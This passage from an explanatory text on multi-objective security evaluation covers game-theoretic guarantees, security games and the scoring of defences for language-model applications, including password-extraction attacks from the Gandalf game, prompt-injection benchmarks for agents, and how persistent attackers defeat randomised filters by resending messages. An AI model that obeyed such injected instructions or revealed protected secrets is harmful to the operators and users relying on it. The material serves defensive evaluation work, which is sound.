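| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 3 | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Defence 4 | (4, 1) | (2, 3) |

Used alone, defence 3 guarantees (3, 3) and defence 4 guarantees (4, 3). A defender who uses defence 3 two-thirds of the time and defence 4 otherwise has expected losses of (8/3, 7/3) under either attack. Randomising improves both guarantees, and the new pair of losses is a result that can actually happen. Ghose and Prasad call this a Pareto-optimal saddle point. It exists only if the same two strategies would be in equilibrium if the players cared about only one objective, whichever it was, which they say is rare.

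Even then, the guarantee covers only expected losses. Fernandez, Puerto and Monroy (1998) object that actual results may violate it when players randomise. In this example, the defender's guaranteed security loss is 8/3, but she uses defence 4 a third of the time, and her loss against attack A is then 4.

Ghose and Prasad also show that a player can sometimes choose a strategy by ranking outcomes instead of weighting the objectives. In their combat game, a player can win, lose, draw or die together with the opponent, and both players prefer a draw to dying together. A player who can guarantee at least a draw can consider only the strategies that do so, then choose the one with the best chance of winning. An operator could likewise discard every setting that might allow both a breach and an outage, then choose the remaining setting with the lowest chance of a breach. This works only if at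 least one setting remains.

### Keeping average losses within limits

A spam filter or intrusion detector faces attacks repeatedly, so its operator can adjust to the losses so far. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied what a player can guarantee about average results in a repeated game with several objectives. A target set of results is *approachable* if the player can bring the long-run average as close to it as she likes, with probability approaching 1, whatever the opponent does.

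Suppose a small security team can watch either the customer database or the website each day, and an attacker targets one of them. An attack on the unwatched one causes a loss of 4, in stolen data or lost service.

| | Attack on database | Attack on website |
|---|---|---|
| Team watches database | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Team watches website | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the team tosses a coin each day, its security levels are (2, 2). Another fixed mix can lower one level only by raising the other. The team wants its average loss to be at most 1 on each objective.

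Blackwell's theorem covers targets that are closed and convex. *Convex* means that the target contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a set of upper limits does. If $S$ is the target, then

$$S \text{ is approachable} \iff \text{for every } y \text{ there is an } x \text{ with } L(x,y)\in S$$

Here $L(x,y)$ is the list of expected losses. The team can use a different $x$ for each $y$, so this condition is easier to meet than one that requires a single strategy to work against every attacker. If the attacker chooses the database with probability $q$, the team can watch it with the same probability. Both expected losses are then $4q(1-q)$, which is at most 1, so the target is approachable.

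In practice, the team doesn't know $q$, and the attacker may change it every day. Blackwell's strategy needs only the average losses so far.

1. If the average is inside the target, the team can watch either asset.
2. If it is outside, the team finds the nearest point in the target and draws a line through that point, at right angles to the gap between the two.
3. It then chooses a mix for which the day's expected loss is on the target's side of the line, or on the line itself, whichever asset the attacker chooses.

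In this game, the team can follow the third step by watching each asset with probability proportional to how far its average loss exceeds the limit. If the average losses are 1.3 for data and 1.1 for service, they exceed the limit by 0.3 and 0.1, so the team watches the database with probability 3/4.

The team can't guarantee limits of 0.9. An attacker who tosses a fair coin each day makes the two expected losses add up to 2, whatever the team does, so they can't both be below 1. Limits of 0.9 are therefore *excludable*, meaning the attacker can keep the average at least some fixed distance from them. Anand and colleagues explain that every closed convex target is either approachable by one player or excludable by the other.

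Lecture notes from MIT give an equivalent condition: a target is approachable exactly when the player can force every half-space that contains it. For a target made of upper limits, each such half-space is a limit on a weighted sum of the losses. In the example, if data theft has weight $w$, the team can watch the database with probability $w$ and keep the expected weighted loss at $4w(1-w)$, which is again at most 1. The defender can therefore meet separate limits in the long run if it can guarantee the matching weighted limit for every choice of weights, even if each choice needs a different strategy.

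With one objective, a limit is approachable if it is at least the value of the ordinary game, according to notes from Columbia University. The defender can already guarantee that value with a single fixed mix, so repetition doesn't improve her guarantee. In the team's game, which has two objectives, repetition halves the guaranteed limits from 2 to 1. But extra objectives don't always make repetition useful. In the first example, an attacker who always uses A causes a security loss of at least 3 under either defence, so the operator can't approach limits below 3.

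Long-run guarantees can also take a long time to become useful. For the team's game, Blackwell's argument bounds the expected distance from the target at about 0.4 after 100 days and 0.04 after 10,000 days, or 27 years. A spam filter may make 10,000 decisions in an hour. The team also has to know its losses so far, which is difficult if it discovers thefts months later. The limits apply to averages, so they don't protect a company that a single theft could ruin.

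Operators often care more about losses this year than about losses in ten years. *Approachability with Discounting* (Carmona, 2021) defines a version of approachability for this case and shows that it is equivalent to Blackwell's for convex sets.

The theorem can fail for targets that aren't convex. For example, requiring at least one of the two losses to stay below 1 gives a non-convex target, because the midpoint between two acceptable results may break both limits. Blackwell gave an example of a non-convex target that is neither approachable nor excludable. *Weak approachability* (1992) proves that every set is one or the other under a weaker definition that lets the player use a different strategy for each length of game.

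### A separate attacker for each objective

In some settings, each objective has its own attacker. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department has to protect the city's metro from fare evaders, ordinary criminals and terrorists, who threaten ticket revenue, property and lives, respectively. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Security Games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) models the problem as a security game with one objective for each type of attacker.

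As with the rangers and poachers, the defender has a limited number of guards, and each attacker picks his target after seeing her coverage $c$, the chance that she stops an attack on each target. If $U_i(c)$ is her expected utility against attacker $i$ after he has chosen, her problem is

$$\max_c\ \big(U_1(c),\ U_2(c),\ \dots,\ U_n(c)\big)$$

The attackers act separately, so a thief can choose one station while a terrorist chooses another. The utilities in the list can therefore occur together, unlike the worst cases of defence 1. Each attacker pursues his own goals, so these utilities aren't worst cases for the defender. The model also optimistically assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets chooses the one best for the defender.

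An earlier approach, the Bayesian security game, weights each type of attacker by the probability that the defender will face it. Brown and colleagues object that the defender may not know these probabilities, and that she may be unable or unwilling to put revenue and lives on one scale. A single strategy also hides the tradeoffs. The Sheriff's Department told them it would rather choose from a set of strategies than receive one.

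To find this set, Brown and colleagues use a *constraint method*. It maximises the first objective while requiring the others to reach minimum levels, then raises those minimums and repeats. In their two-objective example, where higher scores are better, the method raises the second objective's minimum to 5 above its last score.

| Minimum on the second objective | Solution found |
|---|---|
| None | (100, 10) |
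| 15 | (80, 25) |
| 30 | (60, 60) |
| 65 | (30, 70) |
| 75 | (10, 75) |
| 80 | None possible |

At a minimum of 30, the solutions scoring (60, 40) and (60, 60) tie on the first objective. The method breaks ties by maximising the second, so it returns (60, 60) here and never returns a dominated solution.

A search that only tries different weights would miss (80, 25), although some users might prefer it. Its weighted sum beats that of (100, 10) only if the first objective's weight is below about 0.43, and beats that of (60, 60) only if that weight is above about 0.64, so no weight meets both conditions. Brown and colleagues reject searching by weights for a different reason, which is that it gives no bound on how much of the front it misses.

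Their method does have such a bound. If the step size is $\varepsilon$ (5 in the example), then for every solution the method misses, it finds another that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on any objective. In the example, the front continues up to 78 on the second objective, and the method stops at 75. With more than two objectives, each solution leads to several new problems, each raising the minimum on a different objective.

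Brown and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games, averaging the results over 30 trials. With three objectives and 100 targets, a basic exact solver took 230 seconds to produce the front, and their best exact version took 27 seconds. An approximate version took 4.5 seconds. It repeatedly checks whether there are enough guards to meet a given set of minimums, and uses the results to approximate the highest achievable score.

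The number of objectives limits the method more than the number of targets does. Brown and colleagues ran games with up to 1,000 targets and concluded that the approximate version could handle large numbers of targets. With only ten targets, both versions took under five seconds for two or three objectives, but neither finished within 30 minutes for six. Games with more objectives were manageable when the attackers had similar preferences. If all the attackers had identical payoffs, the front was a single point, and adding more attackers did not change the running time.

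Brown and colleagues also compared the front with the single solution that treats all types of attacker as equally likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, some solution on the front was about 1.9 better on at least one objective, in games with payoffs between −10 and 10. This is weak evidence against using equal probabilities, because any single solution on a front with several points is worse than another on some objective, and the comparison leaves out what the other solution gives up.

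A more detailed front can also be harder to use. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 increased the average number of solutions from 49 to 8,437, too many for a police department to compare one by one. Brown and colleagues discuss ways to display the front in a longer version of the work, *An extended study on multi-objective security games* (2012).

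## Using partly known preferences

Some of the fronts in the last section held thousands of strategies, but most operators know their preferences well enough to narrow the choice. One may know roughly how much worse a breach is than an outage, and another may know how many false alarms her staff can handle. An operator can express this as a weight for each score, a range of weights, a limit on one score, or a product of the scores. Each of these implies a rate for trading one objective against another, and she can check whether she would accept it.

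### A weighted sum of security and usability

Turning several scores into one number is called *scalarisation*, and a weighted sum is its simplest form. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, use one to compare defences for applications built on language models. They define the *developer utility* of a defence $D$ as

$$V_\lambda(D) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(D) + \lambda\,R(D)$$

where $Q$ measures security, $R$ measures usability for legitimate users, and $\lambda$ is the weight on usability, from 0 to 1. A developer with a $\lambda$ of 0 cares only about security and should block every message.

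They propose the *attacker failure rate* for $Q$, which is the share of attackers who never get an attack through, however many they try. For $R$, they propose the *session completion rate*, which is the share of legitimate users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Both rates cover whole sessions because an attacker can fail many times and then succeed.

The attacks come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Over five weeks in late 2024, Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. The game gave each player one of three OpenAI models at random, and one of three tasks for the model: open-ended chat, summarising text, or talking about a single topic. To represent legitimate users, the researchers took 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and wrote 60 borderline ones that look like attacks, such as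 a request to encode a harmless word. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini in open-ended chat. The completion rates are for sessions of one prompt.

| Defence | Attackers who fail | Ordinary prompts completed | Borderline prompts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 66% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Second model that checks replies | 56% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Detailed instructions to the model | 88% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
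| All three | 100% | 97.8% | 67.8% |

With ordinary users, the detailed instructions dominate both the word filter and the checking model, so a developer can rule out those two without knowing $\lambda$. With borderline users, the checking model has a higher developer utility than the instructions if $\lambda$ is above about 0.76. A help desk that answers questions about passwords might therefore need a different defence from a general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues warn against concluding that one type of defence is better in general, because they put more work into the instructions than into the checking model.

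Both rates are incomplete. A player who gets bored and quits counts as a failed attacker, but a thief with money at stake might keep going. The players who beat the detailed instructions in this group needed 35 prompts on average. The completion rate doesn't account for answers that get worse without being blocked. With GPT-4, the detailed instructions cut the median length of replies to harmless prompts by about 15%.

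The researchers work for Lakera, which sells such defences, so they have a commercial interest in finding that added defences are worthwhile. They published the attacks, which lets others check the results.

### Narrower tasks, combined checks and session limits

Pfister and colleagues used the game to study three ways of raising developer utility. One is to narrow the application's task. Players facing GPT-4o-mini beat 1.50 levels on average in open-ended chat, 1.12 when the model could discuss only one topic, and 1.01 when it could only summarise. The order was the same for the other two models.

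The advantage did not hold for every defence. The word filter stopped 66% of GPT-4o-mini's attackers in open-ended chat but only 55% in summarising and 41% in the single-topic task, partly because the filters looked for different words. The researchers ran the harmless prompts only in open-ended chat, so their data don't measure how a narrower task affects legitimate users. Without that, we can't calculate the narrower task's full developer utility.

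Another way is to combine defences. The researchers took the last prompt from each session, removed those that a short instruction stopped, and tested the rest against each of the three single defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three, so the defences catch different attacks. The researchers searched all 256 possible rules for turning three verdicts into one to find the rule with the highest developer utility on the borderline prompts.

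| $\lambda$ | Block if any defence objects | Block only if all object | Best of the 256 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Adding checks can lower the score. At a $\lambda$ of 0.75, blocking on any objection scores 0.68, while letting everything through scores 0.75. The last column probably makes the best rules look slightly better than they are, because a search through 256 rules with only 60 borderline prompts can pick a rule that fits those prompts by chance.

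The third way is to end a session after the defence has flagged a set number of prompts. For this test, Pfister and colleagues kept only winning sessions whose final prompt got past all three defences. Ending each session at the combined defence's third flag would have stopped 75% of them. At a $\lambda$ of 0.4, ending sessions at the second flag gave the highest developer utility with borderline users.

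The harm a session limit does to legitimate users depends heavily on who they are. The researchers had no long sessions from legitimate users, so they built some by drawing prompts independently. At the rates in the first table, a user who sends ten ordinary prompts has a 99.9% chance of staying under three flags, but one who sends ten borderline prompts has only about a 33% chance. The 75% is also likely to be too high in practice, because the recorded players didn't know about the limit. An attacker who did could start a new session or test his ideas more cautiously.

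### What the weight means

A developer asked for $\lambda$ may answer 0.5 because it sounds fair. To see what that commits her to, suppose a share $p$ of all sessions are attacks, each completed legitimate session brings a benefit $B$, and each successful attacker causes a loss $L$. Her expected utility per session is

$$(1-p)B\,R - pL(1-Q) = (1-p)B\,R + pL\,Q - pL$$

The last term is the same for every defence, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing the other two by $(1-p)B + pL$ gives the developer utility, with

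$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)B}{(1-p)B + pL}$$

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, a completed session has utility 1 and an exploit has utility −1,000, then $\lambda$ is about 0.5. It rises to 0.91 if an exploit has utility −100 and falls to 0.09 if an exploit has utility −10,000. If only one session in a million is an attack, a developer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 is treating one exploit as bad enough to cancel out about a million completed sessions.

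Pfister and colleagues require $Q$ and $R$ to be in comparable units, and this formula shows what makes them comparable. Both are shares between 0 and 1, but a percentage point of $Q$ can be worth much more or less than a percentage point of $R$. The formula also assumes that every exploit does the same harm, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

Equal weights can hide the same kind of assumption in intrusion detection. Cárdenas and colleagues combine the share of alarms that are real, multiplied by how often the detector raises an alarm, with the share of non-alarms that are correct, multiplied by how often it stays silent. Each term also has a weight, and they show that these weights act as profits for detecting attacks and for correctly letting normal activity pass. With equal weights, the result is proportional to accuracy, which is a poor score when attacks are rare.

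The derivation of $\lambda$ also assumes that the choice of defence doesn't change how many people attack. If a defence deters some attackers, $p$ differs between defences and the term $-pL$ no longer cancels. In this invented example, 1,000 legitimate sessions arrive under either defence, a completed session has a value of 1 and an exploit has a value of $-1{,}000$.

| | Completion rate | Attackers | Attacker failure rate | Expected exploits | Expected utility |
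|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 95% | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 750 |
| Second defence | 90% | 0.5 | 78% | 0.11 | 790 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the first defence has a developer utility of 0.875 and the second 0.84, so the weighted sum wrongly favours the first. The second defence suffers fewer exploits because it deters half the attackers, but those who remain are slightly more skilled, which lowers its attacker failure rate. An evaluator who expects deterrence should estimate the number of exploits under each defence and use the full expected utility.

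### Ranges of weights

Many developers can give only a range for $\lambda$, so their preferences are incomplete in the sense explained earlier. Like the hospital's manager, they need to compare two options only at the ends of the range. In the test of combined defences, blocking on any objection was better than requiring all three to object whenever $\lambda$ was below about 0.66. At one attack per 1,000 sessions, $\lambda$ is below this value if an exploit is as bad as losing more than about 510 completed sessions. A developer who puts that number between 600 and 5,000 can rank the two rules without a more exact estimate.

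Provost and Fawcett apply this idea to ROC curves in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. The operator plots every setting of every detector, along with the two trivial options of never and always raising an alarm. She then draws the *convex hull*, the boundary a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Whatever the slope of the equal-cost lines, the best achievable line touches the upper left part of this boundary. A setting below that part can't be the best for any costs, so she can discard it, even if no other single setting dominates it.

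If the operator knows the costs only roughly, she has to check a range of slopes against the hull. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, harmless cases are five times as common as the ones she wants to find. A false alarm costs \$10 to \$20 and a miss costs \$200 to \$250, so the slope is between 0.2 and 0.5. One classifier is best throughout that range, and she only has to adjust its threshold. If the slope is instead between 0.5 and 3, three classifiers are each best in part of the range, so she knows that a better estimate of the costs is worth paying for.

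### An option that no weights select

As the last section showed, a search by weights can miss an option on the Pareto front. Suppose a developer has three filters with these invented scores.

| Filter | Attacker failure rate | Session completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.95 |

No filter dominates another. If security has weight $w$, the strict filter scores $0.40 + 0.55w$ and the lenient one scores $0.95 - 0.55w$. The higher of these scores is always at least 0.675, the value at which they are equal when $w$ is 0.5. The middle filter scores 0.65 whatever the weight, so it never scores highest.

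Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer values. If every completed session is worth the same and every exploit does the same harm, one of the other filters is better for her. But suppose users abandon an application that fails them more than half the time, and a large customer will cancel its contract if most attackers succeed. Then the middle filter is the only one she can use. She would never find it by trying different weights, but she would see it on a plot of the Pareto front.

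She might also do better by choosing between two filters at random. Provost and Fawcett prove that tossing a weighted coin to choose between two classifiers can achieve any combination of detection and false alarm rates on the line between theirs. With a fair coin, the strict and lenient filters would average 0.675 on both scores, which dominates the middle filter.

This no longer works if attackers can retry. Suppose each filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, and the application tosses a new coin for each message. An attacker whose message fails can resend it until the lenient filter receives it. After ten attempts, the chance that only the strict filter has received it is one in 1,024. The attacker failure rate therefore drops to at most about 0.40, while a user who sends one message still has a 67.5% chance of completing the session. Using the lenient filter alone would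 be at least as secure, and users would complete 95% of sessions.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the *nag factor*. If a randomised classifier handles each attempt at an attack correctly with probability $q$, it handles all $N$ identical attempts correctly with probability $q^N$. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. They tested a well-known defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against attackers who resubmitted the same image, it was less accurate than a version that reused the same noise every time.

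Their other experiments support their advice to avoid randomness less strongly. For two of the three defences they studied, a fixed version resisted a standard attack about as well as the random one. For the third, robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two, and 88% with full randomness. Yang (2018) had earlier reported, in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, that randomising both training and use made a classifier more robust on intrusion and spam data. Randomness can make an attack harder to design but also help an attacker who can resend one that only sometimes works.

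The developer can keep most of the benefit of mixing by tossing the coin once for each user and keeping the result. The attacker then needs a new account for each toss. Randomising also works better when an attacker loses a lot by failing, as in the earlier app store example, where a malicious developer who was caught lost his future earnings.

### Limits on one objective

An operator who can't weigh false alarms against missed attacks may still know how many false alarms are too many. She can set a maximum false alarm rate and, among the detectors that stay within it, choose the one with the highest detection rate. Statisticians call this the *Neyman-Pearson criterion*. An evaluator can select the middle filter above in the same way. If she requires an attacker failure rate of at least 0.6, the lenient filter doesn't qualify, and she chooses the middle filter over the strict one because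 it has a higher session completion rate.

A limit still implies a cost ratio. If a smooth ROC curve has slope $s$ at the limit, the earlier formula for equal-cost lines shows that the operator is acting as if a miss costs $C$ times as much as a false alarm, where

$$C = \frac{1-p}{p\,s}$$

In the DARPA example, an operator who limited the Columbia detector's false alarm rate to 0.000276 would choose the same setting as one who minimised expected cost with a $C$ of about 59.

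When the choice is between separate products, a limit implies a range of ratios. The company in the first section could buy a detector that catches 88% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, or one that catches 80% and flags 0.01%. One event in 10,000 is an attack. The implied ratios below hold if the company could also flag nothing or flag everything.

| Maximum false alarm rate | Detector chosen | Implied $C$ |
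|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Second | about 1.25 to 1,240 |
| 1% | First | about 1,240 to 82,500 |

A manager who picks 1% because it sounds low is therefore treating a missed attack as at least 1,240 times as bad as a false alarm. She may disagree with that ratio when she sees it. The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If attacks became ten times as common, the same 1% limit would imply a ratio of at least about 124.

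A limit makes most sense when it reflects a real constraint, such as the size of a security team. Provost and Fawcett consider a team that can handle at most $K$ cases. If there are $P$ attacks and $N$ harmless events, the constraint is

$$P_D\,P + P_{FA}\,N \le K$$

They prove that the convex hull always contains the best solution, though it may require choosing at random between two classifiers. Suppose the company's team can handle 500 alarms per million events. The second detector raises only 180, and the first raises about 10,090. The team could fill its spare time by using the first detector for a random 3% of events, but this would catch only about one more attack in every four million events, so the spare capacity is worth very little in this case.

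This kind of limit adjusts to the amount of traffic. If the number of events doubles and the team stays the same size, the acceptable false alarm rate falls by about half. With a fixed rate of 1%, the number of false alarms would double instead.

Strict limits can also lead to poor choices near the boundary. With a maximum false alarm rate of 0.1%, an operator would choose a detector that catches 50% of attacks at 0.1% over one that catches 95% at 0.11%, which few people would want. An evaluator can help avoid such choices by reporting how much detection would improve if the operator relaxed the limit slightly. At the Columbia setting, where the slope is about 261, one more false alarm per 100,000 harmless events would raise detection by about 0.26 percentage points.

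### Multiplying the scores

Some tests of language-model agents multiply usefulness and security. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced a score called *net resilient performance*:

$$S = U(1-A)$$

Here $U$ is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. $A$ is the attack success rate, which in this benchmark is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent uses the attacker's tools. Zhang and colleagues recommend the score for choosing the language model behind an agent. These are four of their 13 results, in per cent.

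| Model | Tasks completed | Attack success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.5 | 54.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 64.4 | 28.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

Mixtral had the lowest attack success rate of all 13 models, but it completed no tasks. The product correctly gives it zero, while a weighted sum would give it credit for security that nobody could use. The ranking by product also stays the same if a harder set of tasks halves every model's completion rate, but a weighted sum might need new weights.

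The disadvantage is that the product has no fixed rate of exchange between tasks and attacks. If the score is to stay the same after small changes in $U$ and $A$, then

$$(1-A)\,dU - U\,dA = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dU}{dA} = \frac{U}{1-A}$$

An extra percentage point of attack success must therefore bring $U/(1-A)$ extra points of task completion. The rate is 2.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.02 points for LLaMA3-8B, which completed 1.5% of tasks and had an attack success rate of 20.3%. A stolen database does the same harm whether the agent that leaked it completes many tasks or few, so an operator whose loss from each successful attack is fixed has no reason to use different rates for different agents.

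Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the product as their main score in *Kairos* and say that it "equally weights attack success and utility", but their results show that it doesn't. The table gives their results, in per cent, for four of the defences they tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Progent restricts which tools the agent can use, CaMeL makes the agent follow a program written before it reads any untrusted data, and Kairos holds back doubtful actions until a second model has reviewed them. The last column, calculated here, is the average of tasks completed and attacks resisted.

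| Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success | Product | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 0.2 | 37.9 | 68.9 |
| Progent | 78.2 | 11.5 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| Kairos | 85.1 | 2.7 | 82.8 | 91.2 |

The product ranks having no defence above CaMeL, while the equal-weight average puts CaMeL slightly ahead, though Hempel and colleagues ran each defence only once. The better choice depends mostly on how much harm a successful attack does to the operator, relative to the value of a completed task. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, CaMeL has the higher expected utility when a successful attack does more harm than about 950 completed tasks do good. An attack on a bank's assistant might well be that harmful, unlike an attack on an assistant that looks up recipes.

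Kairos dominates both Progent and no defence on these two scores, so it ranks above them whatever the value of the product. It doesn't dominate CaMeL, which allowed slightly fewer attacks. At the same base rate, an operator should prefer CaMeL to Kairos only if a successful attack is worse than losing about 18,800 completed tasks.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests agents that connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. It uses a different $U$, which multiplies $1-A$ by the share of tasks completed under attack. It measures task completion under attack because some attacks try to get the agent to use malicious tools that don't exist in ordinary use, so performance without an attack may be a poor guide.

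This version equals the share of attacked runs that are both useful and safe only if completing the user's task and carrying out the attack are statistically independent. For the unguarded agent in the CT0 test, multiplying the rates gives 31.5 useful and safe runs out of 64, but the real number could be anywhere from 26 to 42.
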